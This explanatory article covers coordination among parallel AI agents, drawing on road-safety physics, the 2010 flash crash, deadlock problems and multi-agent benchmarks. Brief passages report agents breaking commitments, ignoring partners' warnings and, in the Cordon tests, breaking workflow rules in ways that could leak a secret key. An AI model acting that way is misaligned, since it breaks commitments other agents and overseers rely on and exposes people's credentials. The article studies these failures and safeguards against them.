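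The Fermat agents reduced this risk by checking most statements before trying to prove them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that this caught several false statements early. One agent had also expected a lemma to take days, but another noticed that it depended on a theorem expected to take months.

### Access and dependency

Partition can remove conflicts over access, in which two agents need the same resource, but not dependencies, in which one agent's work relies on what another produces. In *MAC-Bench*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish tasks that modify a shared resource from tasks that need another task's output. They found that standard benchmarks rarely test either. In two of the three benchmarks they sampled, 98% of the tasks were single pieces of work or mostly serial.

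In the online shop, agent 4's code depended on agent 3's lookup function. The two agents already worked in separate files, so file ownership would have changed nothing.

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes a conflict that is harder to spot. One agent speeds up a price service by adding a cache, which keeps copies of prices so the program doesn't have to fetch them from the database each time. It also changes the existing update function to clear the old copy whenever a price changes. Meanwhile, another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database. Both changes work alone, and git merges them without a conflict. But when the new function cuts a price from 100 to 80, the service can still return 100, because the new function doesn't clear the old copy from the cache.

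To test how agents handle such dependencies, Xia and colleagues used 12 helper functions from Django, a widely used web framework. A script renamed each function, added a required input or changed the type of its result. Meanwhile, an agent running GPT-5.5 wrote code that called the old version. In 105 of 108 runs (97%), the combined code failed tests that each change had passed alone. When the agent received an accurate message about the finished change, 82% of the runs recovered.

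These tasks guaranteed a breaking change, so the 97% figure doesn't measure how often agents conflict in ordinary work. In another test, agents worked on 417 pairs of real Django pull requests, and only one of 834 runs had this kind of failure. But developers had already reviewed and merged the original changes and may have made them compatible in the process, so the rate among unreviewed changes could be much higher.

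A planner can handle access and dependencies together if it has information about both. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* proposes giving agents separate parts of the code and then merging each change after the ones it depends on. In the shop example, agent 3's lookup function would merge first, so agent 4 could test its code against the real function. But if agent 4's dependency on the function were missing from the planner's information, the planner might treat the two tasks as unrelated.

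### What agents lose by working separately

Working in separate copies of the code stops agents from overwriting each other's changes, but it also keeps them from seeing what the others are doing. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) measured how well pairs of agents cope with this on 652 tasks created from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent had to add one feature in its own copy of the code. It could message its partner at any time but couldn't see its partner's files.

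The researchers then merged the two changes, used a small model to resolve trivial conflicts such as formatting differences, and ran the tests for both features. They had written a joint solution for every set of features, so each task was possible.

Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks. A single agent given both features succeeded about twice as often. The single agent didn't have to coordinate with anyone, so the gap measures how much the pairs lost by dividing the work.

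Messages between agents reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models tested, but didn't significantly raise the success rate for any of them. Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of runs had a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Agents that avoided conflicts mentioned more file names and line numbers, so they were in effect using messages to divide up the code.

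Khatua and colleagues use the term "spatial coordination" for agreeing on who edits which lines. To succeed, agents also need semantic coordination, which means agreeing on what the code should do. In one failed run, the agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed which parameter values to use.

Agents also ignored information they had. In an exchange from the experiment quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), one agent warned that its partner's plan would cause a merge conflict, and the partner replied that it would add the complete section anyway. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failed runs and attributed 42% to agents that acted as if their partner weren't doing what it had clearly described, and 32% to broken or unverifiable commitments. Commitments were hard to verify because the agents worked in isolation, so an agent told that a function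 was finished couldn't look at it.

On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is likely even without coordination problems if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work, but the drop was larger than this would explain. If features failed independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, success would have been about 57% with three agents and 47% with four.

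### Results with newer models

Newer models still do worse in pairs than alone. Mediratta and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, which is newer than the Claude model in CooperBench, on a different set of coding tasks. In some tasks, both agents had to change the same code, and their changes conflicted unless someone combined them. Other tasks required the agents' separate changes to agree on an interface, such as a function's name and the data it returns.

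| Arrangement | Success when both tasks changed the same code | Success when the changes shared an interface |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents sending messages freely | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents with the best messaging method | 32% | 77% |
| One agent after the other | 54% | 77% |

The best messaging method gave each agent an inbox and told it to announce every planned change and reconcile it with its partner before continuing. This doubled the success rate on tasks that changed the same code, so CooperBench's finding that messages don't help may not apply to newer models with a stricter procedure. On these tasks, the success rate was still about half that of a single agent, and the procedure used about twice as many tokens.

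Tasks that need changes to the same code are hard to partition. In 58% of the failures on these tasks, both agents' changes passed their own tests but no merge of them passed the joint tests. Nearly all of these failures produced a merge conflict, so the problem was visible. On the tasks with a shared interface, in 53% of failures the changes merged cleanly but did not match in a name, an input or the form of the data.

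Letting one agent finish before the other started recovered most of the lost success and used almost the same number of tokens as parallel work. The second agent could read the first one's code instead of relying on promises about it. But this removed the time savings of parallel work, and Mediratta and colleagues point out that, with 100 agents, each would have to wait for the other 99.

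## Slowing agents down before a conflict

Dividing up the work still leaves some conflicts, and making agents work one at a time loses the benefit of having several. A less drastic option is to let agents work at the same time but slow them down before they do anything hard to undo. Crash records from roundabouts suggest that lower speeds help, but studies of speed limits give clearer evidence, because a new limit changes how fast people drive without changing the road.

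### Why speed matters on roads

Speed affects both the chance of a crash and the harm it does. A driver 30 metres from a stopped car has two seconds before reaching it at 15 metres per second (54 km/h, about 34 mph), and four seconds at half that speed. If the driver can't stop in time, a car going half as fast hits with a quarter of the energy, because the energy depends on the square of the speed.

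The risk of death rises even faster than the kinetic energy. A car has 69% more kinetic energy at 65 km/h than at 50 km/h, but a pedestrian hit by the front of the car is 4.5 times as likely to die, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Road traffic injuries*. When one car hits another in the side at 65 km/h, the occupants have an 85% risk of death.

Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019), in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, combined results from 13 countries where a new speed limit or stricter enforcement had changed the average speed of traffic. They left out speed humps and similar measures, which change the road as well as the speed. The results fit this formula:

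crashes after = crashes before × (speed after / speed before)^α

The best estimate of α was 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury crashes. If average speed falls by 10%, the formula predicts 44% fewer deaths and 34% fewer injury crashes. WHO's figures are somewhat lower. It says a 1% rise in average speed increases the risk of a fatal crash by 4% and of a serious crash by 3%.

Elvik and his co-authors had only 18 estimates for deaths and 31 for injury crashes, and most came from small changes in speed. A different formula, in which deaths fall exponentially as speed drops, fits the data about as well. For a cut from 54 to 27 km/h, the first formula predicts 98% fewer deaths and the second 88%, so neither gives a reliable figure for a change that large.

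The link between speed and injury was no weaker in these studies than in older ones, although cars had become safer. Elvik and colleagues suggest that better brakes and stability control may even strengthen the link, because a driver may now be able to avoid a crash at 50 km/h but not at 55.

### A safe distance that each car can calculate

A self-driving car can use the same physics to decide when to slow down. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Each car applies the rules to what its own sensors detect, with no central arbiter.

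The simplest rule sets the minimum gap between a car and the one in front of it:

d = vr·p + a·p²/2 + (vr + a·p)²/(2·bmin) − vf²/(2·bmax)

- d is the safe distance, which counts as zero if the formula gives a negative number.
- vr and vf are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- p is the rear car's reaction time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- bmin is the least braking the rear car will then apply.
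- bmax is the hardest the front car might brake.

The formula covers the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still speeding up. Suppose the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², bmin is 4 m/s² and bmax is 8 m/s².

| | Both cars at 15 m/s | Both cars at 7.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's distance before it brakes | 7.75 m | 4.0 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 32.0 m | 9.0 m |
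| Front car's braking distance (subtracted) | 14.1 m | 3.5 m |
| Safe distance | 25.7 m | 9.5 m |

Halving the speed cuts the safe distance by 63%. At 15 m/s, a slow reaction time of 1.5 seconds would double the distance to about 51 metres.

Slowing cars down doesn't have to reduce the number that get through, because slower cars can drive closer together. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the safe distance, about 1,760 cars an hour pass a given point at 15 m/s and about 1,860 at 7.5 m/s.

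Cars driving towards each other need much more room, since both have to stop. With the same reaction time and acceleration, and both cars braking at 4 m/s², the safe distance at 15 m/s is 79.5 metres, about three times the distance for cars going the same way.

When the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car may accelerate by no more than *a* during its reaction time. It must then brake at *bmin* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still too small, it may not start. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors proved that a car following this rule never hits the car in front from behind. Two cars can't collide while the gap is safe, and the safe distance leaves the rear car enough room to stop if it follows the rule as soon as the gap becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later applied formal verification, a method of mathematical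 proof, to the rules for cars going the same way and for cars driving towards each other.

The proof assumes that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than bmax, and that the rear car's sensors and brakes work as specified. In the 15 m/s example, a front car that braked at 10 m/s² instead of 8 would need 2.8 metres less to stop, and the rear car could hit it.

The rule also cannot stop other drivers from hitting a car that obeys it. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot prevent a crash if the cars around it swerve or fail to brake. The wider set of rules therefore includes the principle that "right-of-way is given, not taken", so a car with priority must still allow for one that fails to yield. If everyone followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no crashes.

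A designer could make the assumptions safer by choosing a very high value for bmax. In the extreme case, each car would treat the one ahead as if it had already stopped. At 15 m/s the safe distance would rise to 39.75 metres, and the number of cars passing each hour would fall by about a third. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose reasonable values, which would make the safe distance a centrally designed rule that each car applies locally.

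They preferred a rule they could prove safe because testing on the road would take too long. Showing that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours of driving would take about 30 billion miles, and a change to the software could mean repeating the test. Companies that regularly replace the model behind an AI agent have a similar problem.

### What speed means for software agents

For a software agent, which has no momentum, the nearest equivalent of speed is the number of irreversible actions it takes in the time someone needs to notice and correct a mistake.

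Suppose the online shop has an agent that issues 10 refunds a minute, and a fault makes all of them too large. If staff take 30 minutes to notice, the agent will have issued 300 bad refunds. Limiting it to one refund a minute would reduce that to 30, and so would noticing the fault within three minutes.

These refunds correspond to the distance a car covers before the driver brakes. Agents have no close equivalent of braking distance, because staff can usually stop an agent almost at once, apart from requests it has already sent. Slowing down therefore helps less than it does on the road. Cutting the refund rate by 10% prevents 10% of the bad refunds, whereas cutting traffic speed by 10% prevents an estimated 44% of deaths. The benefit could be larger if one agent's mistakes lead other agents to make more mistakes.

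The simplest way to slow agents down is a rate limit, which caps how many actions they can take in a given time. If each agent has its own limit, the total still grows with the number of agents, so 100 copies each limited to one refund a minute can issue 100 a minute. A shared limit prevents this but needs a common counter, which acts as a small central arbiter. The shop may also need to limit how much money the agents refund, since one refund of $50,000 could do more damage than a hundred of $50.

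### Holding back actions until they are ready

A rate limit slows both harmless and harmful actions. A staged commit lets the agent keep working but holds back the effects of its work until the system has checked them. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines the general principle that an agent's work becomes permanent only if it meets the task's conditions, and otherwise the system reverses or compensates for its effects.

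*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates a system outage. The agent reads logs that happen to contain a secret access key, summarises them, and prepares a message to the engineers' chat channel. Each step looks reasonable, but together they could leak the key. The Cordon system makes file changes in a separate copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. Before it releases either, it checks the whole task, including where the information in each message came from.

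In tests on 45 risky workflows, agents without protection broke the rules every time. Methods based on existing defences caught only 14 cases in time, while Cordon caught all 45. Average task time also fell by 25 to 28%, but this figure excludes waiting for approval, which could be the longest delay in practice.

Actions that can be undone need less protection than those that can't. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The paper's system lets the agent make the bookings immediately, because the system can cancel them later, perhaps for a fee. It holds the email until the whole trip is ready. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

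In one test, Atomix blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 valid ones. That result depends on someone having correctly labelled emails as irreversible. In another test, each action had a 30% chance of a fault, and agents using Atomix completed 57% of 30 tasks without leaving unwanted side effects. Most alternatives completed 0 to 7%, but restoring a saved checkpoint and trying again did about as well as Atomix, at 53%.

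The system also needs to check that the agent's information is still correct. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans to promote a data snapshot to wider use after finding that it has passed its checks. Before the agent acts, another program updates the snapshot, giving it a new version number. The plan is still safe if the update only added an audit note, but not if it recorded a failed check. A rule that blocks the agent whenever the version number changes would stop it in both cases. Checking whether the snapshot is still eligible for promotion would let the safe plan continue, but this works only if the designer has included every condition that matters.

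A check can be as simple as making an agent read its new messages before it places an order. If a payment succeeds but the confirmation never arrives, the agent may also retry and pay twice. Atomix gives each action a unique key so that the system can recognise a repeat.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

During the flash crash, fast automated trading programs interacted and a central mechanism stopped them. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash together. MarketWatch published an edited summary of their report in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

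At 2:32 p.m., when markets were already falling, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-Mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The group's program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The group had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number, but this time the program took about 20 minutes.

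The 9% target limited the program's share of trading but set no fixed cap on its speed. High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell in a fraction of a second, bought some of the contracts and resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold even faster, although too few buyers were holding on to the contracts. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

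Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, calculate that the futures fell 5.1% in about 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic Stop Logic then halted trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon began to rise, even though the fund group's program kept selling until about 2:51. The futures gained 6.4% in the 23 minutes after the low.

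CME Group, which owns the exchange, credited the halt with helping the recovery. It pointed out that the futures stopped falling while share prices, which had no equivalent mechanism, kept falling steeply. The timing supports this, but CME Group had an interest in defending its own system, and a single event can't show what would have happened without the halt. FIA, a futures industry association, reported that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal, but that the number of offers in the market stayed much lower than before.

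The exchange paused futures trading for everyone at once, then let everyone resume together. In the stock market, many firms' trading programs paused separately when prices moved too far. Each firm had good reasons to stop, such as checking whether its data was wrong. But when many withdrew at once, some shares had almost no buyers left. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values, some at a penny or less and others at up to $100,000.

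A local rule to stop when something looks wrong can make things worse if other agents depend on the one that stops. A car that brakes for no reason mostly just delays the drivers behind it, provided they have kept a safe distance. But a trading firm that stops buying leaves sellers without a buyer they need. AI agents that rely on one another's work could have the same problem if each decided separately to pause.

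The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, so even these were partly reversible. But the regulators found that uncertainty about which trades would stand could make firms less willing to trade. The SEC approved a trial of central pauses for individual stocks, which stopped trading in a stock across US markets for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues likewise recommended short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening. CME Group still uses pauses, and its *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* describes a two-minute halt if its US stock index futures move more than 3.5% within an hour overnight.

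### Delays, queues and agents that never proceed

A five-second pause did futures traders little harm, but longer or more frequent delays can cancel out the benefit of using agents. Suppose the shop's agents request 12 refunds a minute and a shared limit allows only 10. After an hour, 120 refunds are waiting and a new request waits 12 minutes. Human approval can create an even longer queue. If 100 agents each propose six actions an hour and a person needs one minute to review each action, the shop needs ten full-time reviewers.

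Long queues can also make actions less safe. The longer a refund waits, the more likely the customer's order has changed since the agent checked it. The agent then has to check again and perhaps rejoin the queue. Some delays do harm directly, such as when an agent is waiting to install an urgent security fix.

Designers can reduce these drawbacks by delaying only irreversible actions. *MemTX* (2026) describes a gate that lets reversible actions through but blocks a refund until the agent has confirmed or dropped its belief that the customer qualifies. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and can try again. *MemTX* also measures how often the gate blocks actions unnecessarily.

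The MemTX gate can also block an action while another agent has an unconfirmed change in progress. If that agent crashes before confirming or withdrawing its change, the blocked agent could wait forever unless the system eventually discards the change. Atomix releases an action only after its coordinating program has established that no earlier conflicting work can still arrive, and Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that a crash or network failure can stall this process too.

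A time limit can prevent an endless wait, but when it expires, the system should cancel the action and tell someone. If the system allowed the action instead, a crash elsewhere could let a blocked payment go through unchecked.

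## Yielding rules and how they avoid deadlock

A yielding rule can cause deadlock even when nothing has crashed. Whether it does depends on the rule itself, so a designer can check for it before any agent runs.

### What a yielding rule needs

Both agents must be able to observe whatever a yielding rule depends on. Two coding agents can't apply "the more urgent task goes first" if they can't see each other's deadlines. Even order of arrival can fail, because two agents whose clocks differ slightly may each conclude that they came first. GitHub avoids this problem by numbering pull requests itself.

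The rule must also make one agent yield and let the other go. If each has to let the other go first, neither can proceed. The rule must cover every encounter, including ties and meetings of three or more agents.

The last requirement is that the waiting can't form a circle. A rule can give the right answer for each pair of agents and still fail this test, as four drivers can find out at an all-way stop. Order of arrival settles most encounters there, but a driver who arrives at the same time as another yields to the car on the right. Suppose four cars arrive together:

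| Car on the | Yields to the car on the |
|---|---|
| South side | East side |
| East side | North side |
| North side | West side |
| West side | South side |

Suppose four cars reach an intersection at the same time, one from each side, and each driver must yield to the car on the right. Every driver can see that car, and the rule determines which of the two yields, but all four wait because each has a car on the right. Three cars don't deadlock. If the west side is empty, the northern driver has nobody on the right and goes first, followed by the eastern driver and then the southern one.

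No other rule based only on the cars' relative positions would help, because the junction looks the same from each car. With any such rule, all four drivers would wait or all four would go. The rule has to use something that differs between them, such as a compass direction, a number or a coin toss.

A fixed ranking avoids deadlock because one of the waiting cars always has the highest rank and can go. For example, north could go before east, east before south and south before west. But on a busy day the western driver might wait for hours. Going by order of arrival is fairer because new cars join behind those already waiting, and the ranking is then needed only to break ties.

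### Traffic laws for robots

Shoham and Tennenholtz designed traffic laws with proven guarantees for robots on an n-by-n grid. They call such a rule a social law, a restriction on agents' actions that prevents conflicts without negotiation at run time.

Under their first law, the robots need no sensors. Every robot moves constantly along one winding loop that passes through every cell of the grid. The robots can't collide, because they all move at the same speed and in the same direction around it. But on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, a robot whose target is one cell behind it must make 9,999 moves to get there.

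The second law is for robots that can detect others one cell away. It lays a network of one-way roads over the grid, with neighbouring roads running in opposite directions. At a junction, the first robot to arrive goes first. If two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority. Small blocks of cells lie between the roads, and a robot that enters a block follows a set route through it and back to the road.

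Because the roads are one-way, only two robots can reach a junction at the same moment, one along a row and one along a column. Four can't meet there as the four cars did, so the simple rule "columns first" settles every tie.

When there are few robots relative to the size of the grid, a trip that would take t steps on an empty n by n grid takes about t + 2n steps under this law. A 100-step trip on a 100 by 100 grid would take about 300 steps. Robots spend most of the extra time in a long compulsory stop inside the block, where they can switch off to save energy. Without that stop, the trip takes about c × t steps, where c is the time a robot needs for its first move after standing still. If c is 1.5, the 100-step trip takes about 150 steps. Shoham and Tennenholtz suggested that quick acceleration might be worth more to the robots than sophisticated communication.

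They also considered numbering the robots and letting them move one at a time. This would prevent collisions, but with 50 robots each trip could take 50 times as long, and robots could still block one another. Someone would also have to change the schedule whenever a robot joined or left.

### How hard it is to find a good law

Shoham and Tennenholtz then asked whether a computer could find a good law for any group of agents. In their model, each agent has a state, such as its position on the grid, and its actions change that state. A law is a list of pairs (a, φ), each forbidding action a whenever condition φ is true. For example, a might be "enter the junction" and φ "another robot got here first".

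The designer marks some states as focal, meaning that an agent may have to travel between them. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent that obeys it has a plan that is certain to get from one to the other, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. A stricter law makes planning easier because the other agents are more predictable, but it also leaves each agent fewer actions to choose from.

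Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed law fairly quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The proof turns a logic puzzle already known to be hard into a problem about laws. Each clause in the puzzle offers three options, such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false", and the solver must make at least one option true in every clause without contradiction.

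Each clause becomes one step on a path, with one action for each option. The action for "x is true" moves the agent forward only if the law forbids the action for "x is false". A law that lets the agent reach the end of the path therefore solves the puzzle. Finding such a law is difficult because a ban that lets the agent move forward at one step may remove the only action that works at another.

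The result is less discouraging than it sounds because the designer needs to find the law only once, before the agents start, so the search can be slow. The problem also becomes much easier if an agent's state splits into a few small parts, such as its location and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect each part, as is the case for many real machines.

Language models can now propose the rules. *TraceFix* (2026) gives a language model a plain description of a task, which lists the agents and their shared resources but not the order in which the agents should lock them. The model writes a coordination protocol, and a program called a model checker searches it for deadlocks and for cases where two agents hold the same resource. When the checker finds a problem, the sequence of events that led to it helps to repair the protocol. The benchmark has 48 tasks from fields including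 software development and manufacturing.

### The dining philosophers

Agents can also end up waiting for each other in a circle when each needs two things at once. The standard example is Edsger Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem from the 1960s. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at the same moment, each then waits for the neighbour on the right to put a fork down.

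This deadlock can't happen if the forks are numbered from 1 to 5 and each philosopher has to pick up the lower-numbered of their two forks first. Four of them start on the same side as before, but the one between forks 5 and 1 now has to start with fork 1, on the other side.

The proof works for any number of agents and resources. Suppose that everyone who holds a fork is stuck waiting for another. The agent holding the highest-numbered fork in use can only be waiting for a fork with a higher number. Nobody holds such a fork, so the agent can take it and isn't stuck, which contradicts the assumption.

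The proof assumes that philosophers put their forks down after eating. It guarantees only that some philosopher will eat, so another could still go hungry.

### Ordering the shop's files and merges

Suppose agents in the online shop lock files before editing them. Agent 1 has locked *sorting* and needs *settings*, while agent 2 has locked *settings* and needs *sorting*, so neither can continue. If both must lock files in alphabetical order, both ask for *settings* first. One gets it and the other waits without holding any locks, so the agent with *settings* can also lock *sorting* and finish.

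This kind of deadlock matters more for language-model agents than for ordinary software. *CoAgent* (2026) notes that a database typically holds a lock for milliseconds, whereas an agent may hold one for minutes while the model works. Agents also tend to read far more of the code than they need, so if they lock everything they read, they block more of the other agents. *CoAgent* predicts that deadlocks will become routine under these conditions. Restarting one of the agents would break the deadlock but waste all of that agent's work so far.

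A fixed order is hard to follow because an agent often discovers what it needs as it works. If agent 1 has locked *sorting* and then finds that it needs *settings*, it has to release *sorting* and then lock both in the right order. By then another agent may have changed *sorting*, and agent 1 would have to redo part of its work.

An ordering rule prevents deadlock only if it covers every reason one agent might wait for another. The merge rule described earlier, in which each pull request waits for lower-numbered ones, can't cause deadlock on its own, because the lowest-numbered pull request doesn't wait for any other. But it can cause deadlock when combined with another kind of waiting. Suppose agent 4 had opened its pull request before agent 3 did. Under the stricter version of the rule, agent 3 would have to wait for agent 4 to merge. But agent 4's tests can't pass until agent 3's lookup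 function is in the main branch, so neither could merge.

### Language models at the table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested whether language models could avoid deadlock in the dining philosophers problem without being given a rule. Five copies of the same model each controlled one philosopher. At every step, a copy could pick up its left fork, pick up its right fork, put down what it held or wait. A philosopher holding both forks automatically ate and then released the forks. Each copy saw only its own two forks and its own record of meals. The instructions explained what a deadlock was and asked the philosophers to avoid it, eat as many meals as possible between them and share the meals fairly.

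Each run lasted up to 30 steps. A run counted as a deadlock if every philosopher held exactly one fork at the end of any step, even though they could still have put a fork down, or if time ran out before everyone had eaten enough. The results below are each model's deadlock rate, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The number of runs listed for each model is the number in each of the two conditions.

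| Who controlled the philosophers | Runs | All acting at once | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% (11–47%) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% (34–74%) | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% (48–86%) | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% (59–88%) | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% (74–97%) | 0% |
| Random choices | 30 | 13.3% (5–30%) | 0% |

When all the players acted at once, no model deadlocked less often than random players. Identical copies in identical positions tend to reach for the same side, as in the four-car standoff, while random players rarely all do the same thing. But GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 ate about 50% more meals per step than the random players, even though they deadlocked more often.

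Taking turns removed deadlock for most models, because each philosopher could see what the previous one had done. The main exception was Claude Opus 4.5, which deadlocked in 60% of its 20 runs. In the runs that failed, it chose to wait about 36% of the time, compared with 11% for Gemini in its successful runs. The Claude philosophers alternated between waiting and trying to pick up forks they couldn't get, and none of them put a fork down. These runs failed because time ran out, so waiting too readily can stop a group just as grabbing everything can.

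### What stopped the deadlocks

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the highest deadlock rate. In all of these tests the philosophers acted at the same time:

| Change | Runs | Deadlock rate | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 30 | 86.7% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% | 0.56 |
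| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5% | 0.53 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 20 | 85% | 0.15 |
| Advice to predict what the neighbours will do | 20 | 5% | 0.59 |
| Advice to wait sometimes before picking up a fork | 20 | 0% | 0.28 |
| A rule for which fork to take first | 20 | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 30 | 10% | 1.11 |

A single round of messages probably failed because all the philosophers wrote at once, so they could all announce the same plan with no chance to change it. With three rounds, they could respond to one another and settle on different roles, and they did what they had said they would do 76% of the time. However, three rounds needed four to five times as many calls to the model. The rule about forks took only a paragraph in the instructions and produced more meals.

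With only 20 runs, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. Only Gemini was tested with extra message rounds, memory and different instructions, so the other models might respond differently to these changes.

A deadlock at a round table requires every philosopher to hold one fork at the same time, which is less likely with ten philosophers than with five. In a shared codebase, two agents can deadlock over two files no matter how many other agents there are, so the improvement with ten philosophers doesn't mean that larger teams are safer.

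Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's ability, determines whether the agents coordinate. Their results for Gemini support the claim about the protocol. But the choice of model matters too, because GPT-5.2 and Gemini had very different deadlock rates under the same protocol, with confidence intervals that don't overlap.

### An odd-even rule

In DPBench's successful rule, even-numbered philosophers take their right fork first and odd-numbered philosophers take their left fork first. DPBench calls this "resource ordering", although the rule numbers the philosophers rather than the forks.

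Deadlock is also impossible if at least one philosopher always takes the left fork first and at least one always takes the right fork first. In a deadlock, each philosopher holds one fork, and they must all hold the fork on the same side. If one holds its left fork, the neighbour on that side can't hold the same fork, so it must hold its own left fork, and so on around the table. But a philosopher who always takes the right fork first never holds only the left one, and the reverse is true of a philosopher who always takes the left fork first, so a table with both kinds can't reach this state.

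On a round table, the odd-even rule is equivalent to numbering the forks in a certain way and having everyone pick up their lower-numbered fork first. This equivalence may not hold when a designer applies the rule elsewhere. Suppose odd-numbered coding agents lock files in alphabetical order and even-numbered agents lock them in reverse. If agents 1 and 2 need the same two files, each can lock one and wait for the other, causing a deadlock that a single locking order for all agents would prevent.

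The odd-even rule was also the least fair condition tested, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 1 means that everyone ate equally. When two philosophers reached for the same fork, the test always gave it to the one with the lower number. Under this rule, some neighbours always reach first for the fork between them, so the same philosophers probably lost repeatedly.

*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B, an open model, deadlocked in 87 to 90% of runs with five philosophers, before and after further training with reinforcement learning. Four closed models and the open model Mistral-Small 24B stayed below 54%. The evaluation score could be high even when no philosopher ate, so a high score didn't show that the agents had coordinated.

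Both experiments predate the models released in the second half of 2026, which may do better. As late as August, *Position* (2026) called for benchmarks of how well agents anticipate, detect and resolve conflicts, including by backing off. But better models would still need a way to break ties between identical copies.

### Robots that lend each other priority

Warehouse robots face a harder problem than the philosophers because the floor cells they compete for keep changing as they move. *Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding* (Okumura, Machida and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method that plans one step at a time, using a ranking that changes as the robots work.

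At each step:

1. Every robot that hasn't reached its goal adds 1 to its priority. A robot that has reached its goal drops to a value below 1. Small fixed differences between the robots prevent ties.
2. The robot with the highest priority chooses the neighbouring cell closest to its goal. The others then choose in order of priority, avoiding cells that are already taken.
3. If a robot chooses a cell where another robot is standing, it lends that robot its priority. The second robot must then choose a cell to move to and may push a third robot out of the way, and so on.
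4. If a robot has nowhere to go, it reports this to the one that pushed it, which tries its next-best cell.

Lending priority matters when robot A has high priority, B has low priority and C is in between. If B is in A's way and C is blocking B's only exit, B needs to borrow A's priority to make C move.

Okumura and colleagues proved that every robot eventually reaches its goal if every pair of neighbouring cells is part of a loop of at least three cells. The robot with the highest priority always gets the cell it chooses, because the robots it pushes can move around the loop, and the last of them can take the cell the top robot has just left. The top robot therefore goes straight to its goal. Its priority then drops, and another robot has the highest priority.

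A robot needs at most D steps to reach its goal once it has the highest priority, where D is the length of the shortest route between the two cells that are farthest apart. With N robots, every robot reaches its goal at least once within D × N steps. For 50 robots on an open grid of 20 by 20 cells, that is 38 × 50, or 1,900 steps. This is the worst case, and most robots would arrive much sooner.

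The method is also fast, planning each step for 10,000 robots in about 10 milliseconds on a laptop. In 2,500 tests on one large map, with up to 1,000 robots and a 30-second limit, it failed 204 times. A leading method that searches for complete routes failed 1,301 times because it ran out of time. A different limit could change these counts, and the search method found somewhat better routes when it succeeded.

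This yielding rule can also run either locally or centrally. In principle, each robot needs to exchange information only with nearby robots, although messages may pass along a chain of neighbours. In a demonstration with real robots, a central laptop ran the whole method and sent each robot its next move.

### Dead ends, turns and traffic jams

The guarantee fails in a dead end. If one robot is at the end of a corridor and another needs to reach that cell, the first has no way out and the second keeps waiting. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that all robots will be at their goals at the same time, because one that has arrived may have to move aside for another. This matters little in a warehouse, where a robot that finishes one delivery usually starts the next.

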